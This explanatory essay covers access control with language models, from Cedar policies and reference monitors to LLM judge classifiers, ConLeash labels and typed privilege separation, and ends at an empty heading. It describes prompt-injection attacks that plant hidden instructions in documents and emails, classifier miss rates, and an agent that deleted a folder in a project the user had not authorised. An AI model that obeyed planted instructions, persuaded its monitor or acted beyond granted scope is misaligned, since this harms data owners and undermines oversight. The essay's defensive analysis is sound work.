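# Separating fact extraction from judgment when language models enforce access policies

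## How a written request becomes an access decision

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with a resource, such as who may open a file, change a bank record or query a database. Organisations leave most of these decisions to software, which checks each request against written rules and stored records, like the list of current staff, and then allows or blocks it.

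Some of the evidence exists only as prose, such as a manager's emailed approval or the purpose an employee types into a ticket. A person used to have to read such text before a program could act on it. Large language models can now do that reading, so designers of access systems have to choose how far to rely on them. A model can make the access decision itself, or it can turn the text into typed facts (values of a declared type, such as a date or a yes/no) and leave the decision to a fixed policy. The third option is to use no model at decision time.

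In a hypothetical case, a contractor named Dana asks to read a company's customer database for an audit. Her manager replies by email, "Fine by me once legal has signed off." The company's policy permits access if five conditions are met. Dana must be employed (a current contract counts) and the approver must own the data, both of which the company can check in its records. The approval must be unconditional, the purpose must be audit or support, and Dana must not have requested an export. The company can check these three only by reading the request and the email.

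### The parts of an access-control system

Programmers often write access checks straight into an application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a policy language that Amazon Web Services uses, illustrates the problems this causes with a made-up to-do-list program. The program's function for fetching a list contains four nested tests and refuses any user who is not an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the tests wrongly. An auditor has to read the code to find out whether editors can do everything readers can, and adding a new kind of user requires edits in several places. Cutler and colleagues favour moving the rules into separate policies and having the application send one unchanging query to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to facts and returns the same answer for the same input.

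The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) calls the engine a policy decision point and names the parts around it. The policy enforcement point carries out or blocks the action according to the decision. A policy information point supplies the facts, and people write, test and store the rules at a policy administration point.

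In an example on the AWS Security Blog, a photo-sharing application calls a policy engine when someone tries to view a picture. The engine returns Allow or Deny without handling the picture itself, and the application shows the picture or reports a refusal. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine with its own rule language, Rego, separates decisions from enforcement in the same way.

### Attributes, and a rule that tests them

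Older schemes grant access by identity, with a list of names attached to each file, or by role, giving every manager the same access. Attribute-based access control is more general. Hu and colleagues define it as granting or denying a request by testing attributes of the person, attributes of the resource and conditions such as the time of day against a set of policies. An attribute is a name with a value. In their example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another nurse, it assigns the attributes without changing the rule.

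Each attribute needs an authority responsible for it. The guide suggests that this might be a security office for clearances and a personnel department for names, and it calls for organisations to define each attribute and list its allowed values. It also mentions automated scanning tools that assign attributes to documents, so using software to derive facts from content is not new to access control.

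Dana's policy fits in one Cedar rule:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read",
  resource == Database::"customers"
)
when {
  principal.employed &&
  context.approver_owns_data &&
  context.approval_unconditional &&
  (context.purpose == "audit" || context.purpose == "support") &&
  !context.export_requested
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds information about that request. The symbol `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", and `!` means "not". Cedar denies requests by default, so a request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Cutler and colleagues guarantee that the engine always reaches the same decision for the same request, data and policies.

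That guarantee covers only the step from facts to decision. According to the Cedar documentation, the application is responsible for gathering all the relevant information and passing it to the engine. The engine receives `approval_unconditional` as true or false, not the manager's email, and it applies the rule the same way whether a clerk, a database or a language model supplied the value. If that value changes from false to true, the same rule gives Dana access.

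The effect of a missing fact depends on the type of rule. According to Cedar's guide to writing policies, a condition that refers to a missing attribute does not match, so a permit rule safely results in a denial. But according to Cedar's security notes, the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. If the company had written its export ban as a separate forbid rule and the export value were missing, the engine would ignore the ban, and a permit rule could still allow the request. Cedar's validator guards against this if the company has declared the value optional, because it then requires the rule to check that the value exists before using it.

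### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Even a correct engine can't protect data that a request can reach by another route. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, addressed this problem for computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might be hostile and many of whom could write programs. Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the operations open to that user, such as read or write, in each cell. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credited the underlying ideas to Lampson and to Graham and Denning, who had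 worked on models of protection in operating systems.

The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson assessed a Honeywell computer of the day against these three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system performed input or output for the program. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism in those cases because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

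Anderson noted that any programs not subject to the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. By extension, so must a model whose output an engine accepts as fact. The engine may be tiny and thoroughly tested, but Dana's access now also depends on the model, and nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. The nearest precedent is authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. Anderson left it outside the reference monitor and assumed that it worked.

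*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles in its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. It describes one of them, complete mediation, as the primary underpinning of a protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check treated sceptically, because a change in authority makes the remembered result wrong until the system updates it.

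A fact that a model extracted on Monday is a remembered result of this sort. If legal signs off on Tuesday, or the manager withdraws the approval, the stored value is out of date even though the email has not changed. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) take a similar precaution with actions that AI systems propose. In their design, a positive decision can lead to a single-use grant, which the system validates again at the moment of use because evidence may have expired or an approval may cover an earlier version of the action. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. The trials used a small in-memory store, so they show that the scheme runs but provide little evidence about how it would perform in a company's live systems. Wu and colleagues also state that the design does not establish that the evidence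 is true.

Cedar's default denial matches another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access unnoticed. Extraction errors can have either result even when the engine denies by default. Dana complains if a model wrongly reports that the approval is conditional, but if it wrongly reports that the approval is unconditional, she gets the data and nobody has a reason to check.

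### Three jobs for a language model

Access rules usually begin as ordinary prose, and a model can help translate them into formal rules. Hu and colleagues describe this translation as awkward because the prose may be ambiguous and one organisation's "Job Lead" may be another's "Task Lead". The model drafts the Cedar rule before Dana asks for anything, so people can test the draft before it takes effect. They can also run a Cedar tool that searches for a request that two sets of rules would decide differently. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a policy was rewritten to stop interns from creating to-do lists, and the tool showed that the new version also stopped them from listing the to-do lists they owned.

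The model extracts facts at the time of the decision. It receives Dana's request and the manager's email and returns values that fit a schema, which lists the typed facts it may return and the values allowed for each. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, the model is now a source of attributes, like the personnel records. Their guide allows an organisation to attach a measure of confidence to an attribute, based on the authority behind it, how fresh it is and how often it is validated, and to use that measure in the decision. A company could attach the same kind of measure to facts from a model.

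In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) gives models a similar role in systems that answer questions from company databases. The model interprets the question, while policy checks outside the model determine which data the user may reach. Ahmed's central condition is that "untrusted model output cannot expand the authorized data set". Dana's policy cannot meet that condition as it stands, because the model's "yes" for unconditional approval expands what she may read, and the email is the only evidence for that answer.

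The remaining job is to make the decision in the engine's place. The model receives the policy, the records, the request and the email, and returns permit, deny or ask a person. An enforcement point may still carry out the answer. This job differs from extraction in the question the designers ask the model, though the two can look much alike from outside because in both a model processes Dana's email while she waits. For extraction, the designers might ask "Is this approval unconditional?", which calls for some interpretation but is narrower than "May Dana read the database?"

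### Dana's request, layer by layer

When a model extracts the facts, Dana's query first reaches the enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the database, which holds the query and requests a decision. The application checks the company records and finds that Dana's contract is current and that the manager who wrote the email owns the customer data. The extraction layer, which turns text into typed facts, then sends the request and the email to the model and receives three values back.

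| Typed fact | Allowed values | Value for Dana | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | yes, no | yes | company records |
| Approver owns the data | yes, no | yes | company records |
| Approval is unconditional | yes, no | **no** | manager's email |
| Purpose | audit, support, other | audit | Dana's request |
| Export requested | yes, no | no | Dana's request |

The last row already hides a small choice. Dana did not mention an export, and a yes/no type turns her silence into a "no".

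The five facts go to the judgment layer, the step that turns typed facts into permit, deny or ask a person. Here it consists of the Cedar rule and the engine that evaluates it. Four of the rule's conditions hold, but the approval condition fails. No other rule permits the request, so the engine returns Deny. The gateway blocks the query, and the customer data is not released. Cedar can return only Allow or Deny, so a company that wants a person to decide some cases has to build that step around the engine, perhaps by forwarding to the legal team any request that fails only the approval condition.

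Suppose the model had treated "Fine by me" as the whole message and returned "yes". The engine would return Allow every time anyone made the request with the same facts, and the gateway would release the data. But the manager had in effect asked for a second approval, and the wrong value removes that safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement separation of privilege and recommend it because no single accident or deception is then enough to gain access. Anyone who compares the value with the email can find the mistake in seconds, but a reviewer who checks only the rule and the engine will find nothing wrong.

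Designers disagree about the model's role. Some would let the model decide, because a model that can understand the email can also weigh it against the policy. Others would have the model only extract typed facts and leave the decision to a fixed policy, so that people can inspect the facts and the rules separately. A third group would keep models out of the decision path and base access on deterministic rules and records alone, which in Dana's case would mean a manager's approval in a form with fixed choices. The essay *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues bluntly for this third approach.

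## The case for letting the model decide

Supporters of letting the model decide argue first that the rule is hard to write. Dana's policy names two acceptable purposes, audit and support. If another contractor needs the same database at midnight to trace a data breach, the policy denies access, though most managers would want to allow it. The company can add a third purpose, but it can't foresee every case. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) make the general point that good access control decisions depend on contextual factors that nobody can list exhaustively in advance.

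When the rules don't settle a case, software usually asks a person, and people who get many such questions stop reading them. Claude Code, for example, is Anthropic's programming agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, and carries them out through software tools. Its users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

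Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone proves little. A research vendor therefore ran an experiment for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since their own code was not at risk. Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Even so, the gap suggests that human approval is a poor standard of safety.

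One argument for letting a model decide is that it can weigh purpose, context and preference together. Groschupp and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning systems for permissions needed a long set-up or a fixed list of features. A large language model already has broad knowledge of common software and security practice, and it can read a description of the situation and a person's stated wishes without special training.

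### A test on phone permissions

Groschupp and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei tested the idea on smartphone apps that request access to the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Each of 307 participants in the UK and the US wrote a privacy statement, a short description of their preferences. A participant might write, "I share location only for the purpose of navigation." The participants then made 14,682 decisions across 111 tasks.

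In 84 of the tasks, participants knew only the app and the permission. The other 27 also described a situation. In six of these, the researchers classed the permission as essential because the user had asked for something that required it, such as taking a picture with the camera. In another six, they classed it as clearly unneeded because it brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose or the user's current activity. They classed the remaining 15 as matters of preference.

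Six models first decided without any privacy statement, and the researchers compared each answer with the majority's.

| Model | Agreement with the majority, all tasks | Unneeded requests denied (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 6 |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 84% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 3 |

All six models allowed every essential request. On the unneeded ones, agreement with people was a poor guide to safety. Grok 3 matched the majority of people almost as often as GPT-4.1 did but denied half as many of these requests. GPT-5 matched the majority less often but denied all the unneeded requests, while the majority denied four. Some models accepted plausible excuses, such as that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. Six requests are too few to rank the models, but they show that the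 choice of model can change who gets access.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Mistral each participant's privacy statement and compared the models' decisions with that person's own. Average agreement rose from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Among the extreme cases, the people with the largest gains had written strong statements and acted on them, while some of those with losses had done the opposite of what they wrote. Personalisation also made Mistral less safe on the unneeded requests, where it allowed what the person had denied in 8.8% of cases, up from 4.4%.

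People don't always stand by their first answer, so the researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions and its reasons. In 611 cases, the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to grant access. Participants sided with the model in 49% of these cases and against it in 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They were far more willing to accept a stricter answer than a looser one. They accepted the model's decision 60% of the time when they had allowed access and the model had denied it, but 27% of the time when they had denied access and the model had allowed it. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive.

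They estimated from these results that GPT-4o, given the privacy statements, succeeds 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. The estimate adds the share of decisions on which the person and model agreed to the share on which they disagreed and the model was right, judged by either participants' feedback or the expected answer. For the tasks without a described situation, that gives 71.0% + (29.0% × 54.9%) = 86.9%. The method is generous because it counts every agreement as a success, even if the person and model were both wrong. For example, GPT-4o denied the unneeded requests 86.5% of the time, but its estimated success rate on them is 93.5% when judged by the expected answer. The extra seven points come from cases in which the participant also wrongly allowed the request.

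A working system could pass uncertain cases to the user if it could identify them. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its answer. GPT-4o's confidence correlated with the share of participants who had made the same choice (r = 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none), but GPT-4.1's did not (r = -0.02). When the researchers accepted GPT-4o's approvals only at 100% confidence and its denials at 50% or above, it decided 64% of cases and never allowed a request that the person had denied. However, 30% of those decisions denied requests that the person had allowed.

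All six models are now old, so these figures are a weak guide to what current ones can do. Two features of the study matter more for a company. First, Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try to trick the model, for example by prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. Second, phone owners decide about their own data, so a model largely succeeds if it matches their considered preferences. Dana doesn't own the customer database, and her manager's wishes count only as far as company policy gives them weight. The researchers also warn that a model may have much less information about a company's internal systems than about popular Android apps.

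### Judge models in commercial products

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model as a judge of what agents do. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an administrator writes rules in plain English, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. When the agent's model proposes a tool call (an instruction to run a particular tool with particular values), a gateway intercepts it and sends it to the judge with the rules and the conversation so far. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the call does not run and the agent receives a denial message.

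Google calls this component a policy engine, but unlike Cedar, it has the judge interpret the English rule at every decision instead of first translating the rule into a formal language.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. A fixed rule could enforce a refund limit, since the amount is a number in the tool call. It would be harder to write one for the drafts, because whether the user wanted them deleted depends on the meaning of a conversation.

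The product's limits come from its use of a model. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run without enforcement. Sehrawat also advises companies to put any fact a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions, because the judge relies on the text it receives. Google Cloud tells administrators to avoid weak wording like "Try to avoid..." because phrasing affects the judge's verdicts. The sample set-up in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* blocks requests if the judge is unavailable. It also requires agents to call their models without streaming, because the judge does not evaluate responses that arrive piece by piece.

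Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person who used to click "approve" with a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules still apply before any model takes part. A "deny" rule blocks an action, and an "ask" rule forces a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits to files inside the project then go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is also a language model. Its first pass gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, a second pass reasons in writing before it decides.

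The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something, and removed the tool output because hostile instructions tend to arrive in it.

The classifier's rules are also written in prose. Some denials are absolute, while others can be overridden by a listed exception or an explicit request. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Companies can add their own rules.

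In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. An extraction layer can misread Dana's email in the same way, so this kind of error is a risk whether or not the model decides.

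Later tests were more adversarial. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs separately tested prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

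### Training the decision into the model

Google and Anthropic give the model the rules as text when it makes a decision. Another approach is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples so that it learns to apply the rules itself.

Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, for a class-management system with seven policies. One policy allows a student to review homework only if the author has submitted it, nobody has graded it, it has fewer than three reviews, and the student neither wrote it nor has already reviewed it. A generator produced 10,000 artificial requests, each with the correct decision and a written explanation. The model reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for an attribute-based system and 14.5% for a role-based one.

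That comparison overstates the model's advantage. The generator computed the correct decisions by evaluating the policies, so a program that evaluated the same policies would score 100%. The conventional systems presumably did badly because they lacked some of the conditions. LLMAC shows that a model can learn to imitate a rulebook closely, but a company that already has the rulebook in executable form would get fluent explanations by switching to the model, while introducing a 1.5% error rate.

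In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write out its authorization reasoning before it answers. The input carries permission labels for the user, the tools and any retrieved documents. The model first states which labels the request requires, then which ones the user holds, and then whether to proceed. It should answer only if the user holds every required label. On tool-calling tasks, accuracy for authorised users stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in all three models tested. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral 7B's accuracy for authorised users fell by ten points. Li and colleagues report that almost no unauthorised attempts succeeded.

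When the labels are already in the input, a few lines of ordinary code can compare them without error. The method has a stronger claim where the protected information is in the model's own parameters, because an outside filter then has no document to withhold. Li and colleagues express the dependence of the answer Y on the written reasoning T, given the input X, as follows:

```
P(Y, T | X) = P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T)
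```

This equation holds for any text a model writes in sequence. Training can make a refusal very likely after the model has written "not authorised", but the equation doesn't rule out an answer.

### Replay, traceability and the deny-only judge

The main objection to all these designs is that nobody can reliably replay a decision or trace it to a rule. If Cedar refuses Dana's request and she disputes it a year later, an auditor can rerun Cedar on the stored facts and identify the condition that failed. A judge model may return a different verdict on the same input, and its maker may have replaced it by then. Google logs the judge's rationale, and Claude Code shows the name of the rule behind a denial. These records help, but a model wrote them, and even a convincing rationale may not reflect what produced the verdict.

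Supporters can reply that people are inconsistent too. Groschupp and colleagues accept that models can be unpredictable and ask designers to compare that risk with the arbitrary choices of tired users. The comparison is fair when the alternative is sending users a stream of prompts, but weaker when a fixed rule could have made the decision.

A more substantial reply is to limit what the judge can do. In a deny-only design, an action goes ahead only if the fixed rules permit it and the judge does not block it. A judge that is wrong or has been fooled by an attacker can then block legitimate work or fail to block something harmful, but it can't allow anything the fixed rules deny. An auditor can still rerun the fixed rules for every decision. Google's product works this way when a company keeps its ordinary permissions in place, since Google Cloud states that the judge complements access controls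 and does not override them.

How much this protects Dana's company depends on the fixed rules. If they test only the two facts in the company's records, they permit her request, and only the judge, which reads the email, can still refuse it. If the judge overlooks "once legal has signed off", she gets the data, just as she would if the model had made the whole decision. The company could instead require a recorded sign-off from legal. The judge could then do little damage, but it also couldn't help the contractor who needs the database at midnight, and exceptional cases like that one were the reason to have a model decide.

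Auto mode is partly deny-only. The classifier cannot override the fixed "deny" rules, and Anthropic tells organisations to use them for anything that must never run. But when no fixed rule covers an action, the classifier's approval replaces a person's, and a mistaken approval lets the action go ahead.

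## The case for typed facts and a fixed policy

A model that returns only typed facts never approves a request. It reports that Dana's manager set a condition, and the policy engine refuses her request. Supporters of this design argue that the same facts and policy always give the same decision, so an auditor can replay and explain it. They also argue that a narrow type, such as yes/no, has no room for an instruction, so someone who controls the text can't use it to tell the system what to do. Neither property ensures that the facts are true.

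### Replaying a decision

An auditor can rerun Cedar on stored facts, but extracting facts from the same email again may produce different ones. A company that wants to replay decisions must therefore keep both the facts and the policy version. Before the company tightens a rule, it can also run the new version on the stored facts from last year's requests and list every decision that would have changed, without calling a model. Dana can also see from the failed condition what she needs to fix.

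*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) separates extraction from decision in the same way for AI agents that call tools. Its system, ConLeash, covers tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that leaves permissions to the program hosting the agent. Many such programs offer only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for a whole tool. If a user chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool so that the agent can look up prices in a sales folder, the agent can also search the entire home directory.

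ConLeash has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests) read each tool call and describe it with four labels.

| Label | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | exact (one file), parent (its folder), local (the computer's files), intnet (internal network), extnet (public internet), ctxt (the agent's working context) |
| Destination of the data | the same six values |
| Sensitivity | untainted, tainted |
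| Effects | any of read, write, delete, execute, spawn |

The program rejects any value that isn't on the list and asks the model again. This catches malformed labels but not wrong ones. ConLeash adds a safeguard for sensitivity labels by tracking sensitive data from one call to the next. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, ConLeash treats the archive as sensitive too. When the tracked label is stricter than the model's, the tracked label applies.

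The labels then go to a solver for Datalog, a logic language whose programs always finish. The solver checks whether the call falls within something the user has already allowed, which requires an ordering on the labels. If ⊑ means "is no broader than", the locations form two chains:

```
exact ⊑ parent ⊑ local
intnet ⊑ extnet
```

The value ctxt stands apart and is comparable only with itself. Sensitivity and effects are sets, and one set is no broader than another if the other contains it, so {read} ⊑ {read, write}. A call with source s, destination d, sensitivity t and effects E falls within a rule only if it does so on all four labels:

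```
(s, d, t, E) ⊑ (s′, d′, t′, E′)
    if and only if
s ⊑ s′  and  d ⊑ d′  and  t ⊆ t′  and  E ⊆ E′
```

In an example from the paper, the policy has three rules:

```
1. ALLOW (parent, ctxt,   {untainted}, {read})
2. ALLOW (local,  ctxt,   {untainted}, {read, write})
3. DENY  (local,  extnet, {tainted},   {write})
```

The agent now tries to read one ordinary project file into its context. This call has the labels (exact, ctxt, {untainted}, {read}). Rule 1 covers it because exact ⊑ parent and the other three labels match. Rule 2 also covers it because exact ⊑ local and {read} is contained in {read, write}. Rule 3 does not, because ctxt and extnet are not comparable. Rule 1 is narrower than rule 2, so it governs, and the call goes ahead without a prompt.

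Suppose the agent then tries to read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password hashes. The call's labels are (local, ctxt, {tainted}, {read}). Rules 1 and 2 fail on sensitivity, and rule 3 fails on destination. No rule covers the call, so ConLeash prompts the user. It also prompts the user when the narrowest rules that cover a call disagree. In either case, the failed or conflicting comparisons fully explain the prompt.

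This ordering suits permissions better than prohibitions. Rule 3 covers a call that only writes sensitive data to the internet. A call that both reads and writes has the effects {read, write}, which are not contained in {write}. Read literally, the prohibition therefore misses the broader action. ConLeash can avoid this problem because it turns users' own prohibitions into separate Datalog rules that can test for a single effect. No permission can override these rules. A company that uses the ordering for its own deny rules should check whether they miss such calls.

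Users write those prohibitions in English, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. A model drafts the Datalog rule, a separate call to the model drafts test cases, and the solver checks the rule against the test cases before it takes effect. Users add permissions more gradually. When ConLeash prompts the user about a call, it offers narrower and broader scopes, such as one file or its whole folder, and the user's choice becomes a new rule.

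In a study with 16 participants, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which limited the permission's scope, and in 13.3% of decisions with the usual buttons, which applied it to the whole tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and all 16 said they would trust it over a model's judgment if the two disagreed. One praised it for using logic instead of a probabilistic classifier. Its solver does use logic, but the labels it uses come from a language model.

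### How well the labels held up

The researchers built a benchmark of 984 traces, each a sequence of 2 to 19 tool calls, for 13 real tool servers. A model wrote the traces and the researchers reviewed them. In 640 traces, the agent goes beyond what the user has allowed, called an escalation. In another 141, it violates a prohibition, and the remaining 203 are harmless. Across all 3,538 steps, ConLeash made the right decision 98.2% of the time.

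| Measure | Traces using one server | Traces using several |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations caught | 1,125 of 1,125 (100%) | 315 of 315 (100%) |
| Prohibition violations caught | 247 of 260 (95.0%) | 94 of 96 (97.9%) |
| Traces with every step right | 96.1% | 82.6% |

The last row matters for long tasks, where a small error rate per step adds up. When a task used several servers, about one trace in six contained at least one wrong decision.

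The researchers derived the correct decisions by simulating ConLeash's own algorithm on the intended labels. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the model assigns those labels, and it can't show whether four labels capture everything a user cares about. The errors support this reading. At 98.2% accuracy, about 64 steps were wrong, including 15 missed violations. Most of the others were needless prompts, which occurred because the model extracted labels inconsistently, giving a later call stricter labels than it had given an approved call to the same tool. The missed violations came instead from limits in ConLeash's policy language. For example, it can't distinguish internal from external email addresses, which a rule must do to enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events.

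Inconsistent extraction did little harm here because the errors were on the strict side, but the solver doesn't guarantee that. If the model labels a sensitive file as untainted and the tracking doesn't correct the label, rule 2 silently allows the agent to read the file.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls, they classified 291 as crossing a boundary the user had set. ConLeash caught 278 of these, or 95.5%. A standing "Always Allow" permission caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, caught six.

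Li and colleagues explain that auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself, while ConLeash checks whether it goes beyond what this user has authorised. In one session, an agent that had been working in project A deleted a folder in project B. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary local file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user's consent covered only project A. The researchers labelled the crossings by ConLeash's own definition, so a low score for auto mode was likely from the start. The comparison also counts only the crossings each system caught, so it doesn't show how often ConLeash would have interrupted these developers needlessly.

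Extraction by the language model took 4.69 seconds per call, and the policy check took 8.2 milliseconds. The researchers expect that preparing and caching labels in advance could remove most of the delay. Most of the errors also come from the language model, since the policy check is exact and has formal guarantees.

The researchers acknowledge that those guarantees hold only relative to the extracted labels. The same limit applies to Cedar, which would consistently repeat a wrong decision about Dana.

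### Types too narrow for an instruction

The second argument is that separation limits what attackers can do. Suppose the email the model reads contains a hidden instruction to export the customer database. A model with access to the database might obey. Operating systems have long reduced this kind of risk through privilege separation, in which the part of a program that handles untrusted input has few powers. Willison adapted the idea to language models in 2023. In his design, a privileged model chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but can't act.

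The quarantined model returns its answers in sealed variables, which the privileged model can pass along but not read. This works if a user wants a summary of an email, because the system can show the summary without the privileged model reading it. It fails when the next action depends on what the text means, as in Dana's case.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the other model only integers, floating-point numbers (numbers that can have a fractional part), booleans (yes/no values) and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. They argue that an instruction needs free text, which none of these types can hold. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

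They tested the method on three agents, comparing each with an unprotected version.

- The shopping agent has to buy a product that matches a request, and anyone can write the product reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
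- The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to steal the user's calendar. The quarantined model returns time slots from a fixed list. The description of the meeting stays in a sealed variable.
- The bug-fixing agent repairs software on the basis of a public bug report. The quarantined model returns a category of bug, the expected size of the repair, and the file numbers and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that has not seen the report writes three repair plans, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best one.

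| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros alone are modest evidence, because each agent faced a single fixed attack text. They confirm that the software works as designed, but the security claim depends on the types, since a yes/no value cannot contain a command whichever model produces it. The claim is therefore more durable than the other figures in the table, which depend on how well GPT-4o resisted injected instructions. Newer models resist them better.

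Restricting an agent to typed facts hurts its performance more when less of the task fits into the types. A time slot contains almost everything the calendar agent needs, so the restriction did not hurt its performance. A bug report contains an explanation, and without it the agent's success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable schema for bugs. Dana's email is closer to the calendar case as long as the manager writes something the schema anticipates. If he replies "Yes, but only the European customers", the schema has no field for that condition, and the model has to record his reply as a yes or a no.

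All three agents send the typed values to another language model, which might follow an instruction if it received one. Dana's company is safer in this respect because it sends them to Cedar, which doesn't follow English instructions. An instruction in a free-text field would not take control of Cedar, but it could cause trouble later, for instance if the company adds a "reason" field and a second AI agent reads it when closing the ticket.

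Putting the text into named fields doesn't solve this, because a single permissive field can still carry an attacker's instructions. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a design in which one agent reads untrusted content and passes structured data to another that can act, and acknowledges that the defence weakens if attackers can put instructions into the fields.

### How much one answer can carry

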